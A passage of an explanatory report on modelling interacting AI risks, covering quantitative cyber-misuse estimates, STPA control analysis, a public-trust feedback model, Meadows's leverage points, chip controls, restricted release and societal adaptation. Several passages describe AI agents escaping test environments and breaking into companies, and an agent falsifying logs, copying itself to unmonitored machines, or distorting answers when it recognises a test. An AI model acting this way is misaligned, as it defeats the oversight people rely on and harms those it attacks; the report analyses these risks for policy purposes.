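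The drawback is that these networks get large. One with eight facts and monthly steps needs 192 boxes to cover two years, and one with daily steps needs more than 5,800. Monthly steps would be too coarse for the attack on Hugging Face, which was over within a week, while daily steps would be wasteful for laws that take a year. The tables also grow quickly, since a fact with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities and one with ten needs 1,024. A modeller can reuse the same tables at every step only if the relationships stay the same, which is doubtful when a new AI model arrives every few months.

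### Estimating harm one scenario at a time

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way to express the danger from AI as an amount of harm per year. It has six steps:

1. Choose a small set of scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and method gives 560 possible cyberattacks, so they keep only a few that are common, plausible or likely to change because of AI.
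2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI, using past cases.
4. Choose indicators, mainly benchmark scores, that could show how much AI changes each factor.
5. Ask experts to make the connection. For example, if a certain task is the hardest that an AI model can solve, how likely is a criminal group with that model to succeed in writing the malware it needs?
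6. Combine the answers by drawing random values from the experts' ranges many times, which gives a range of possible totals.

Because the four factors multiply, modest changes in each can produce a large change in expected harm. If 100 groups each make five attempts a year, 4% of attempts succeed and each success does $1 million of damage, the expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI raises every factor by half, the expected harm rises about fivefold, to $101 million a year.

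Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, expected harm was higher when attackers had the best AI models of autumn 2025 than when they had no AI. The largest proportional increase was for phishing by amateurs. Expected harm fell for ransomware against large companies and for espionage by the most capable states, partly because the estimators thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. They lowered several factors slightly, and these small reductions combined into a large one. The fall was also partly an artefact, because the estimators sometimes gave narrower ranges for attacks with AI than for attacks without it, which lowered the average.

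No single factor explained the increases across the nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one. For attacks on large infrastructure, the estimators thought current AI offered little help with sophisticated break-ins, but that a model able to solve every benchmark task would probably help. This is what you would expect if a bottleneck were limiting the harm. The figures are only illustrative, as the group stresses, and AI models simulating experts supplied most of them.

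The method uses a Bayesian network that covers a single year, so it has no feedback. For example, it leaves out the loop in which more successful attacks make crime more profitable, which draws in more attackers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't calculate how the number of attackers depends on the chance of success.

The omitted effect could be large. Suppose AI raises the chance of success by half, and every 1% rise in successful attacks attracts 0.5% more groups. The loop gain is then 0.5, and successful attacks rise to 2.25 times their old level, instead of 1.5 times without the loop. The estimates may already include some of this effect, because the experts were asked to consider whether AI would entice new attackers. A modeller who added the loop would have to avoid counting those attackers twice.

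Running the model one year at a time would bring in some feedback, because each year's result could set the number of attackers and the strength of defences for the next. But the scenarios might not stay accurate over several years. For instance, the ransomware group Cl0p used to both lock and steal its victims' data, but increasingly it only steals. Murray and colleagues don't claim that the method works for harms that spread gradually through society, such as disruption of the job market. It is best suited to estimating the harm from familiar kinds of attack over the next year.

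### Looking for failures of control

Nancy Leveson's Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) does not use probabilities. It treats accidents as failures of control, and engineers can apply it to a system with feedback loops without removing the loops. An analyst first names the losses to prevent, then diagrams who or what controls each part of the system, identifies how each control action could be unsafe, and works out why that might happen. An action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller doesn't take it when it is needed, takes it when it does harm, takes it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.

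Take the danger that people lose control of an AI agent. A simple drawing would have the agent at the bottom, then the system that monitors it, then the company's managers, and at the top the regulators, courts and voters who constrain the company. One control action is to shut the agent down:

- Nobody shuts it down, because its logs don't show what it is doing.
- Someone shuts it down while a hospital depends on it.
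- Someone shuts it down days late, after it has broken into another company.
- Engineers shut it down but restart it before they have repaired the weakness it used.

Each of these has a different remedy. OpenAI was slow to stop the Hugging Face attack because it lacked information, so more power to shut down agents would not have helped.

Every controller in the drawing needs to know what is happening below it, understand what this means, make a decision and have some way to act. Unlike the chemicals in a chemical plant, a capable AI agent might be able to interfere with any of this. It could falsify the logs, or copy itself to computers that the company doesn't monitor. People can also use AI to weaken the controllers higher up, for example by lobbying against regulation or flooding voters with propaganda. Automating research removes some of the employees who might have noticed a problem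 and objected.

These connections run upwards, from the controlled system to its controllers, and can form reinforcing loops. A breach that weakens monitoring makes the next breach easier to carry out and harder to detect. Loss of control could therefore be a series of escalating failures, and an analyst who looks only for one decisive moment could miss several chances to interrupt it. AI can also strengthen the controllers, for instance by reading far more logs than any team of people could.

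STPA lists ways a system can fail but doesn't estimate how likely they are. The list for a whole industry could run to hundreds of entries, and it will leave out any connection that isn't in the diagram. It would make sense to use STPA to find the dangerous loops and a numerical method to estimate the strongest few, but according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), AI researchers often develop scenarios and numerical estimates separately. Jackson and colleagues add that there is no agreement on which kind of model suits which AI risk, and that results from different kinds are hard to compare.

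### A model of trust and controversy

In *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, Lai, Liang and Huang (2026) built a model with feedback for AI systems that governments use to make decisions, such as who receives welfare payments. They use it to study whether public trust recovers after a scandal or keeps moving further from its original level.

The model follows a group of people through a series of time steps. Each person has a level of trust in the AI systems, between 0 and 2, and a sense of how much controversy surrounds them. There is also a memory of past controversy, which fades. In simplified form, the rules for each person are:

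next trust = *a* × (trust of the people they listen to) + (1 − *a*) × (their original trust) − *b* × controversy

next memory = *γ* × memory + *β* × controversy + *α* × trust

controversy = *μ* + memory

In the first rule, people partly follow others, partly return to their original opinion, and lose trust when there is controversy. In the second, *γ* is the share of the memory that lasts until the next step, *β* is how much new controversy existing controversy creates, and *α* is the effect of trust on controversy. In the third, *μ* is the controversy that arises anyway.

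The main simulation uses *γ* = 0.5, *β* = 0.4, *α* = 0.005 and *μ* = 0.1. If we ignore the tiny effect of trust, each unit of controversy adds 0.4 to the memory. Half of that remains after one step, a quarter after two, and so on, so the loop gain is 0.8 in total. A steady source of controversy therefore ends up with five times its direct effect, which raises the baseline of 0.1 to 0.5.

Trust recovers after a shock if the largest eigenvalue of the equations is smaller than 1. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a particular pattern of disturbance grows or shrinks at each step. With weak links between trust and controversy, this condition is approximately:

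*γ* + *β* < 1

At 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, a disturbance shrinks by about a tenth at each step and halves in about seven steps. At 0.98, halving would take about 34 steps, and at 1.05 the disturbance would double about every 14 steps. The simulations match the approximation. When Lai and colleagues held *γ* at 0.5 and raised *β*, trust stopped recovering at a *β* of about 0.50.

The condition doesn't depend on people's original level of trust or on the size of the scandal. A society that trusts AI highly may therefore recover badly from a scandal, while a sceptical one may recover well, though only to its usual scepticism. In this model, a large shock takes longer to fade than a small one, but only a change in the parameters can make a stable system unstable, for example if news media began to cover old controversies for longer.

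Lai and colleagues also varied who listens to whom, comparing a random network of ten people with an echo chamber, in which two groups mostly listen to their own members, and with a network built around one influential person. The echo chamber kept the groups' levels of trust about ten times further apart than the random network did, but trust stopped recovering at almost the same point in all three. Lai and colleagues warn that this holds only when memory and self-feeding controversy dominate the result.

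These conclusions depend on the assumptions more than they might seem to. The equations are linear, so they can't produce a tipping point, where a large enough shock changes how the system behaves, though real public trust may well have one. The claim that no scandal can destabilise a stable system therefore follows from using linear equations, and isn't evidence about how the public would react.

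Lai and colleagues also choose the sign of *α*. They assume that trust increases controversy, because a failure attracts more attention when people expected the system to work. Most people would probably guess that distrust increases controversy, which would make the loop between them reinforcing. Under Lai and colleagues' assumption, controversy lowers trust and lower trust reduces controversy, so the loop is balancing. Anything that runs out of control in their main simulations does so because controversy generates more controversy.

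Reversing the sign would make almost no difference at the chosen strengths, but it could matter if the links were stronger. As an example, assume everyone gives others' opinions a weight of *a* = 0.65 and *γ* + *β* is still 0.9. If distrust increased controversy, the system would become unstable once the product of the two links' strengths exceeded (1 − 0.65) × (1 − 0.9) = 0.035. A *b* of 0.1 and an *α* of −0.5 give 0.05, so disturbances would grow by about 3% per step even though the system meets the simple condition for recovery.

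None of the numbers in the model comes from data. Lai and colleagues chose some and drew others at random, and a time step could be a day or a year. They say that researchers must fit the model to survey or social media data before using it to make predictions. The model also leaves out how capable the AI is, who can use it and whether it treats people fairly. If the public forgets about a harmful system that nobody has fixed, this counts as a recovery in the model.

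Its stability condition still makes a vague worry about public backlash measurable. Researchers could track news coverage and trust after several past AI scandals, and estimate how quickly attention fades and how much new controversy the old controversy creates. With weekly data, a sum of 0.9 would mean a disturbance halves in about seven weeks, while a sum near 1 would mean it lasts for months. The data would also show whether controversy rises or falls when trust is low, and so whether *α* has the right sign.

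## Which interventions change the whole system most?

Weakening a feedback loop can reduce harm far more than reducing the event that sets it off, but only if the loop is strong. Researchers have measured few of the loops that matter for AI. Donella Meadows's ranking of places to intervene in a system is a good checklist, though there is little evidence for its order. Among the interventions proposed for AI, chip controls can be powerful but become less effective over time, and restricted release is easy to start but provides only months of delay. Societal adaptation is slower, but probably does the most lasting good where the threat is a familiar kind of attack.

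### Meadows's twelve places to intervene

Meadows's essay *Leverage Points* (1999) ranks places to intervene in a system from weakest to strongest. The table adds an AI example for each and sorts the places into four groups that Abson and others proposed in 2017. Systems Thinking Alliance's *Transforming Systems with Leverage Points* explains this grouping.

| Group | Place to intervene, weakest first | AI example |
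|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 12. Numbers, such as taxes and standards | How much computing power a model must use in training before a safety law covers it |
| | 11. Buffers, the reserves that absorb a shock | Spare hospital staff during a cyberattack |
| | 10. Physical structure | Where the chip factories and data centres are |
| Feedbacks | 9. Delays | How long a company takes to tell the victims of an AI incident |
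| | 8. Balancing loops | How far a break-in leads a company to restrain its training |
| | 7. Reinforcing loops | How much a better model speeds up work on the next one |
| Design | 6. Information flows | Whether outsiders can see the results of safety tests |
| | 5. Rules | Who pays when a company's agent breaks into someone else's network |
| | 4. The power to change the system's own structure | Whether a regulator can write new rules without waiting for a new law |
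| Intent | 3. Goals | Whether developers aim above all to be first |
| | 2. The mindset behind the goals | The belief that if one company stops, another will build the same thing |
| | 1. The power to step outside any mindset | Readiness to ask whether that belief is still true |

The places are in this order because the deeper ones shape the shallower ones. Suppose a law requires a month of safety tests before a model's release. A company that wants above all to beat its rivals can comply by running a month of easy tests. If it has to publish the results, outsiders can see that the tests were easy. If it is liable for harm its tests fail to predict, it has a financial reason to make them hard. A company whose main goal was to avoid harm would run hard tests even without the law.

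Meadows's best-known example concerns information. In a Dutch development of otherwise identical houses, some had the electricity meter in the basement and others had it in the front hall, where residents saw it every day. The houses with the meter in the hall used about 30% less electricity. Meadows was repeating a story she had heard, so it illustrates her point but is weak evidence for it. An AI counterpart might be a duty to tell the victims of a break-in within days, instead of the 84 days that passed in the Medicare case.

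She called the order tentative and said any item could move up or down. A number can matter as much as anything on the list if it controls a reinforcing loop, as an interest rate does for debt. She also warned that systems resist deeper changes more strongly. For example, an AI company can lengthen its tests next week, but nobody knows how to stop AI companies from racing each other.

### The right lever, pushed the wrong way

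Forrester thought that people often find the right lever but push it in the wrong direction. Meadows gives two examples from his work. One is economic growth, which leaders everywhere try to increase, although she thought many of the problems they hoped to solve called for slower growth, different kinds of growth or no growth. The other is subsidised housing. In Forrester's 1969 model of a city, poorer residents were better off with less of it. The newsletter essay *Stop Using Leverage Points* quotes Meadows's explanation that housing programmes built homes without a matching effort to create jobs, and so raised unemployment.

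Meadows observed that American cities later tore down such projects. This only weakly supports the model, because a city may demolish housing that was badly built or badly run, whatever the general effect of subsidised homes. The model's housing result also follows from the relationships Forrester chose to include.

Forrester's (1971) general warning is easier to defend. He argued that ordinary judgement, even when orderly, leads people to wrong decisions about systems with many interacting parts. Reason's *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems (Part II)* lists the traps he described. A programme may treat a symptom at a point with little leverage, help at first but do harm in the long run, or suppress one problem only for another to appear elsewhere.

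Safety testing may be a leverage point that people can push in the wrong direction. Tests of hacking ability show developers and governments what a model can do, but the attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins by Anthropic's models all began in such tests. Each additional test gave a capable agent another chance to get out. While agents could escape the test environments, running more tests at the same speed probably increased the danger, and running fewer, better-isolated tests would have reduced it. Once the isolation is good enough, more testing will improve safety again.

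Forrester's remedy was to simulate a policy before trying it. A simulation can reveal this kind of mistake only if the direction of each effect is correct. Researchers sometimes have to guess the direction, as Lai and colleagues did for the effect of trust on controversy.

### How good is the evidence for the ranking?

There is very little direct evidence that deeper interventions work better. In *Leverage zones in Responsible AI*, Nabavi and Browne (2023) note a lack of long-term experiments showing that a policy turns out better, or even differently, when its designers have considered Meadows's list. They reply that nobody can run a controlled experiment on a whole society, and that the list is useful for suggesting hypotheses and organising a discussion. This is a fair defence of using the list as a checklist, but it doesn't justify ranking the items. Researchers could test parts of the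 ranking, for example by comparing similar industries that changed a reporting rule at different times.

Nabavi and Browne apply the list to "responsible AI", the effort to make AI systems fair, safe and accountable. They reduce the twelve places to four zones called parameter, process, pathway and purpose, which closely match the four groups in the table. They add a fifth P, for problem, as a reminder to ask at which level the problem lies. Their example is a social media company whose AI causes misinformation and extremism. The company could adjust the algorithm (parameter), recruit more varied development teams so that somebody questions their assumptions early (process), or create a board to review its products (pathway). It could also change the system's goal from maximising engagement to something like social cohesion (purpose). They mention Polis, a platform that highlights diverse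 views and looks for consensus.

The example is a thought experiment, so it can't show that the changes would work in this order, but it does show why the deepest change may be the least likely. Nabavi and Browne observe that a for-profit company is unlikely to support anything that could reduce its revenue, and giving up on engagement would directly threaten revenue. They also cite the complaint that partnerships on AI ethics have so far produced vague principles and few specific recommendations. A review board with no power to stop a product counts as a deep intervention on Meadows's list, but it may achieve less than a well-chosen adjustment to the algorithm, because the strength of an intervention can matter more than its place on the list.

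They don't treat their zones as a fixed hierarchy. They recommend combining interventions because a change in one zone affects the others, and they ask for real case studies.

Other critics say the framework itself lacks empirical support, puts too much weight on abstract "deep" changes, and neglects local circumstances and who holds power, according to a summary by Systems Thinking Alliance. Murphy (2022), in *Leverage Is Fractal, Relative… And What Else?*, argues that people who design interventions in systems still need a theory of leverage. Without one, it is hard to say in advance why intervening in one place should have more effect than intervening in another.

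*Stop Using Leverage Points* objects to the metaphor because a lever suggests that someone outside the system forces it to move, while a real intervention sets off responses that feed back through the system. The essay describes a development agency that paid a university to draw detailed feedback diagrams of systems in an African country. The researchers marked leverage points on the diagrams, but the agency then took out each point and redrew it as a straight chain from intervention to result, removing the feedback loops just when they were needed. This is a good reason to include feedback when estimating an intervention's effects, but it doesn't show that people should stop looking for places where a small change has a large effect.

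### When is a loop the better target?

Loop gain lets us check one part of Meadows's order. Suppose 100 extra cyberattacks pay for further attacks with a loop gain of 0.8, leading to 500 in total. If defenders prevent 10 of the first 100, the total falls by 10%, to 450. If they instead lower the gain to 0.7, perhaps by making stolen money harder to spend, the total falls by a third, to about 333.

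That comparison favours the loop slightly, because going from 0.8 to 0.7 is a 12.5% reduction. The table uses equal reductions of 10%.

| Loop gain | Fall in the total if the first disturbance is 10% smaller | Fall in the total if the gain is 10% smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 9% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 47% |

For very small changes, cutting the gain *g* by 1% cuts the total by *g*/(1 − *g*) per cent, which is more than 1% only if the gain is above one half. So Meadows was right to rank reinforcing loops above ordinary numbers when the loops are strong, but the order reverses when they are weak. Cunningham and colleagues calculated a gain of 56% for AI research. At that level, a 1% cut in the gain reduces the total by about 1.3%, so weakening the loop has only a small advantage.

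The benefit of weakening a loop also arrives late. With a gain of 0.7 instead of 0.8, the total is only 6% lower after one trip round the loop and 10% lower after two. Someone who compared the two policies after one trip would conclude that preventing the first attacks was better. If each trip takes a year, few officials would wait long enough to see that weakening the loop works better.

Meadows also ranked slowing a reinforcing loop above strengthening a balancing one. In this formula the two are equally effective, because adding a balancing loop with a gain of −0.1 has the same effect as lowering the reinforcing loop's gain from 0.8 to 0.7. Her preference makes more sense when the balancing response is slow enough to make the system oscillate.

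### Chip controls

A policy's value depends on how much it could change the system, whether anyone can carry it out, and whether its effect would last once everyone else responded to it.

Chip controls work because advanced AI needs a physical product that very few companies can make. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI chips. It relies on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. A government that can influence a handful of companies can therefore limit a rival country's computing power, whereas it could hardly stop people from copying software. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

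Meadows placed physical structure near the bottom of her list because changing it is usually slow and expensive. Here, that slowness makes the controls stronger, because China can't quickly replace the whole supply chain.

Suppose Chinese companies would buy 100 units of computing power in a free market, and the controls block 80 of them. If smugglers supply 10 and Chinese factories produce another 20, the companies still have 50, so the controls have cut their computing power by half instead of 80%. How far this sets them back depends on how fast the leaders are growing. If the leaders' computing power quadruples every year, a rival with half as much is six months behind, and one with a tenth as much is about 20 months behind. Better algorithms could shorten either gap. But the supply of chips also limits how many copies of a finished model a country can run at once, so a shortage can restrict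 its use of AI even after its models are as good as the leaders'.

All the main weaknesses were visible by the end of 2025. On 8 December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The same day, the Justice Department announced it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips, including H200s. Later that month Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine that had not yet produced working chips. In November 2026 the United States was still restricting China's access to its advanced chips. The total amount smuggled is uncertain because the public mostly learns about the smugglers who get caught.

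If Kilian is right that the controls encourage smuggling and Chinese chip-making, they create a balancing loop in which stricter controls provoke a stronger response, which weakens the policy. A strict control could gain more time now but leave the United States with less influence in ten years than a mild one would. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because the Chinese government wanted its own chip industry before the controls began.

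Another side effect is on the race between the two countries. If American companies are further ahead, they could spend longer on safety without falling behind, as Anthropic has promised to do if it has a clear lead. But Anthropic could be well ahead of Chinese developers without being ahead of OpenAI or Google. Restrictions that Chinese leaders see as hostile may also make it harder for the two countries to agree on anything else.

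Export controls also don't restrict domestic developers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American company, whose access to chips these controls don't limit. The chip supply chain might still help governments monitor such companies. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that if developers report their use of computing power and register large training runs, governments can see in advance where new capabilities are most likely to appear. This change to information flows would probably not slow anyone down by itself, but it would let other safeguards start earlier.

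### Restricted release

Limiting a powerful model to selected users gives defenders time to prepare before attackers have anything similar. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages for this reason. A limited release also lets the developer watch how people use the model.

How much time this gains depends mainly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates the lag at about four months, and the UK's AISI estimates it at four to seven months on cyber tasks. The cyber figure is more useful here because an open model could match a closed one on general tests but be worse at breaking into networks, or the reverse.

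The value of the delay depends on how defenders use it. The table shows the share of vulnerable machines that organisations would repair before an equally capable open model arrived, assuming repairs were available on the first day.

| Time to repair half of the machines | Repaired after 4 months | Repaired after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 358 days | 21% | 33% |
| 30 days | 94% | 99% |

At the slower pace, which one study found for flaws in third-party software components, most machines would still be open to attack when the head start ended. Three more months would help a little, but faster repair would help far more. The real situation is worse than the table suggests, because open-source projects have a backlog and many repairs aren't available on the first day.

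Restricted release is much easier to arrange than an export control. One company can do it without a new law or anyone else's consent, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. The company gives up some sales, and it may lose customers if a rival offers a similar model to everyone.

Restricting any one model stops being useful within months, but the policy can last longer if developers restrict each new model in turn. As long as open models stay a few months behind, defenders with early access have better tools than attackers who rely on open models. This would fail if a leading developer published its best model or someone stole it. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after Meta made it available to researchers on request.

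Falling costs also mean that governments can't restrict a fixed level of capability for long. According to figures that Bernardi and colleagues collected, the computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later another company, Mosaic, claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3. A government that tried to control every model at that level would have had to supervise more and more small developers. Bernardi and colleagues think rules for the most advanced models at any given time may remain more workable.

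Restrictions also keep out people with good reasons to use a model. Removing a model's knowledge of virology, or blocking questions about it, may hinder students and scientists who study disease as well as terrorists. In cybersecurity, the developer decides which organisations get early protection, and a small hospital is unlikely to be among them. Safeguards can also block defenders, as Hugging Face's investigators found. It would be safer to let defenders prove who they are and get access before they need it, but each additional user is another way for the model to leak.

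### Societal adaptation

Chip controls and restricted release are meant to limit who has a capability. Bernardi and colleagues ask what society can do once a capability has spread. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of availability, and compare it to preparing for the climate change that will happen anyway. They don't propose it as a substitute for safeguards on the models. The OECD estimated that adaptation received 27% of all spending on climate change, and Bernardi and colleagues want AI policy to give adaptation more weight too.

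The framework follows a causal pathway with five stages: a developer builds a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. For example, criminals might use AI to write convincing personal messages to a weapons manufacturer's employees in order to steal designs and sell them to a foreign state. Adaptation can intervene before the dangerous use, the initial harm or the wider effects.

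- Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive. The company can keep its employees' contact details private, and governments can make punishment more likely.
- Defence makes the use less likely to cause the initial harm. The company can train its staff to recognise such messages and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage after the theft. The company can keep false designs among the real ones, so that the buyer can't trust what it has bought.

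Expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by their success rate and the average damage from each success. Reducing all three by a fifth would therefore cut expected harm by almost half, while reducing only one would cut it by a fifth. The gain will be smaller if criminals switch to another method.

Bernardi and colleagues also apply the framework to elections and to the loss of control over AI decision-makers. Governments could criminalise election interference, cameras could record where a picture came from, and in an extreme case officials could rerun an election, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done after various problems. To keep control of important decisions, governments could limit automation in high-stakes roles, require a person to approve certain decisions and remove AI systems that decide badly. Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and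 make no claim about how well each would work.

Societies have adapted well to some older dangers. Speed limits and safety campaigns helped reduce British pedestrian deaths, for example. But society took decades to act on smoking after its harm was widely understood. A similar delay is worrying for AI because people must repeatedly identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. If one round takes three years and the best models change every few months, the response will often fit a danger that has already changed. Measures that work against many kinds of attack, such as backup copies and regular software updates, are less likely to go out of date.

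Harm from AI may also be hard to recognise. For example, a fraud victim may not realise that the criminal used AI to write a better message. Bernardi and colleagues therefore recommend incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Some damage might be impossible to undo, in which case a society can't wait for the first failure to learn from it.

Before spending money on adaptation, a government needs to know where it is weak. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes three groups of indicators for assessing these weaknesses. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers the resources a country can use straight after a shock, such as medical stockpiles and emergency teams. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term preparation, such as training security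 specialists or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data on cyber, chemical and biological risks. They found several possible improvements, including larger medical stockpiles, better screening of purchases of dangerous materials and closer adherence to security standards in government. They didn't calculate an overall score. They couldn't tell whether Australia was resilient enough, because they had no similar results from other countries and no agreed standard. Recent data were often hard to find, and they found no cybersecurity index detailed enough to be useful.

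Some of the indicators are only loosely related to what they are meant to measure. One suggestion is to estimate the supply of security professionals from the number of GitHub users, most of whom don't work in security. For biological risks, the Australian trial drew on the Global Health Security Index, whose 2019 edition rated the United States and Britain the two best-prepared countries in the world. Both went on to have more Covid deaths per person than many other rich countries. An indicator can show that a country has laboratories and plans, but not whether its leaders will use them well.

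The Medicare incident also suggests that Australia could have excellent emergency teams and still respond late, because it depended on a foreign company to notice and report the problem. A national assessment should probably include how quickly the country would hear about an incident that began abroad. Gandhi and colleagues describe their framework as preliminary and say it needs better evidence about how AI causes harm. They also suggest that developers could use the results to adjust their safeguards for different countries. This could protect less prepared countries but also deny their doctors and security staff the most useful tools.

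Bernardi and colleagues see a side benefit of adaptation: a society that can handle more misuse can allow more open release of AI, which helps research and competition. But if developers respond to better defences by releasing riskier models sooner, some of the safety gain will disappear. Whether that is a good trade depends on how well the defences work, which developers may be tempted to overestimate.

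### When power, feasibility and durability conflict

| Lever | Is it powerful? | Is it feasible? | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Potentially, against a country that can't get chips elsewhere, but they don't restrain developers at home | Yes, with the cooperation of a few governments, and the United States already has them | They weaken as smuggling and domestic production grow, and a president can relax them |
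| Restricted release | Only if defenders use the head start | Yes, a single company can do it | For months with each model, and longer if developers repeat it |
| Societal adaptation | Yes against familiar attacks, doubtful against AI that people can't supervise | Many measures are ordinary, but thousands of organisations have to adopt them | Often for years, if people maintain it |

The levers depend on one another. In the repair example, doubling the head start from four months to eight would raise the share of repaired machines from 21% to 37%, and so would halving the repair time from 358 days to 179. If the two cost the same, faster repair is the better choice, because it will also help against the next model and against criminals who don't use AI. If a longer head start is much cheaper, it makes sense to start there and use the extra time for repair. Chip controls might also lengthen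 the head start, since Chinese developers make many of the best open-weight models.

Keeping the most dangerous knowledge out of widely available models matters more in biology than in cybersecurity, even if it works only for a while. People can't be patched like software, and new vaccines, stockpiles and better ventilation take years to put in place. If an AI system could deceive its supervisors and defeat ordinary security, society might adapt too late, and most of the protection would have to come from how the developer builds, tests and contains the system.

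Governments and companies can also choose the wrong intervention because it is easier to carry out. Restricting a model takes one decision by one company, and a government can announce an export rule in a day. Faster repair requires money and work from thousands of software maintainers, hospitals and small firms. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that governments, philanthropists and companies fund this work before harm occurs. Developers that sell early access to defenders have a particular reason to contribute, because their restrictions protect people only to the extent that someone uses the delay to make repairs.

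## How far can models of interacting AI risks be trusted?

Models of interacting AI risks are useful for exposing assumptions and comparing interventions, but they are not yet reliable enough to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Analysts have to guess many of the inputs, and they know even less about how the inputs affect one another. They also can't check a model's overall estimate against past cases, because no such catastrophe has happened. World3, the computer model of the world economy used in The Limits to Growth (1972), had similar problems, and fifty years of data still haven't settled whether it was right.

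### Factors that move together

Jackson and colleagues used their workshop to list the unsolved problems of AI risk modelling. One is that most risk models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping that malware avoid detection, so an analyst who underestimates one of these abilities is likely to underestimate the other.

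Suppose a risk model multiplies five factors, and the analyst has a 90% chance of estimating each one to within a factor of two. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and there is a 90% chance that the product is right to within a factor of about five. If all the errors are in the same direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 32. Assuming independence can therefore make a result look much more precise than it is.

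One remedy is to estimate how strongly each pair of factors is linked. A model with *n* factors has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five factors form 10 pairs and ten form 45. Analysts seldom have the data to estimate 45 links, and Jackson and colleagues warn that uncertainty about the links can cancel out the benefit of including them. They see this as a good reason to keep models small. Another option is to link every factor to one underlying cause, such as AI's general capability. Ten factors then need only 10 links, though the model would miss other common causes, such as competitive pressure.

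Most models also describe a single moment, with one likely attack against defenders who never change what they do. Real attackers switch tactics when a route is blocked, and defenders respond both during an attack and from month to month. A modeller can add rules for these responses, but the rules require more factors, and adding five to a ten-factor model would raise the number of pairs of factors from 45 to 105.

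The alternative is to keep the risk model simple and revise it often. The workshop participants generally agreed that new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable AI model or the discovery of a new kind of attack, should prompt a revision. A risk model revised only on fixed dates could become outdated when change is fast. For such revisions, modellers need to record each assumption and the evidence for it, so that they can see which assumptions a new event has overturned. Participants doubted that the field had the resources to keep up.

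### Where the inputs come from

Test scores can show that an AI system has an ability, but not how likely anyone is to do harm with it. AISI's tests on a simulated company network, for example, couldn't show how likely a criminal group is to get hold of a model with that ability or to pick a particular target. Scores also become less informative once the best models get nearly everything right, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

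Incident records also often show that an attack happened but not which tools the attacker used, and the main databases of software flaws don't usually record whether AI played a part. Uplift will become harder to measure as AI becomes a routine tool, because analysts will have fewer recent attacks without AI to compare with. Jackson and colleagues think that controlled trials may then be the only way to measure it.

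Analysts turn to experts to fill these gaps, but few people understand both a field such as virology and what current AI can do in it. Skilled general forecasters match specialists on some questions, though it's unclear whether they can judge a technical step in an attack. Both groups overestimated how much AI would help the novices in the biology trial.

Some researchers therefore ask AI models to play the part of experts, as Murray's group did for most of its figures on cyberattacks. This is cheap and quick, and Jackson and colleagues cite promising work in which the simulated estimates correlated highly with human ones. But a high correlation shows only that the two sets of estimates rise and fall together. If an AI model put every probability at a tenth of the human figure, the correlation would still be perfect. Jackson and colleagues also cite a study which found that AI estimates were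 biased towards situations well represented in the training data, and differed from one AI model to another.

Using AI models to estimate AI risk can also be circular, because the model supplying the estimates may have much the same design and training as the one under assessment, and so could share its blind spots. A sufficiently capable model might distort its answers if it recognised what they were for. Jackson and colleagues would not rule out simulated experts, because human experts are scarce, but they want human oversight and much more testing. Agreement among several AI models should not be treated as independent confirmation, since the models were trained on largely the same material.

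### Missing scenarios and missing catastrophes

A model covers only the scenarios its builders include. Many current estimates are therefore better read as lower bounds on total risk, according to Jackson and colleagues.

A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but not that it is acceptable. Suppose a government won't tolerate more than $100 million of expected harm a year. If the modelled scenarios add up to $120 million, the risk is over the limit. If they add up to $80 million, the risk could still be over the limit, because the missing scenarios might account for another $50 million. Even the $120 million total shows that the risk is too high only if the estimates behind it aren't exaggerated, since exaggerated estimates could overstate the total risk even when most scenarios are left out.

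Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophes against records of past ones, as insurers can with floods, and waiting for enough catastrophes to happen would defeat the purpose of the model. Years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10% a year, there would still be a 73% chance of three years passing without one. If it were 1% a year, that chance would be 97%. Three years without a catastrophe are therefore only slight evidence for the lower figure.

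### The world model of 1972

The best-known attempt to model interacting dangers on a global scale is the system dynamics model in *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972), which was based on a prototype by Jay Forrester. The model covers population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100. It treats the world as a single unit, with one average population and one general resource, and about a hundred causal links connect its variables.

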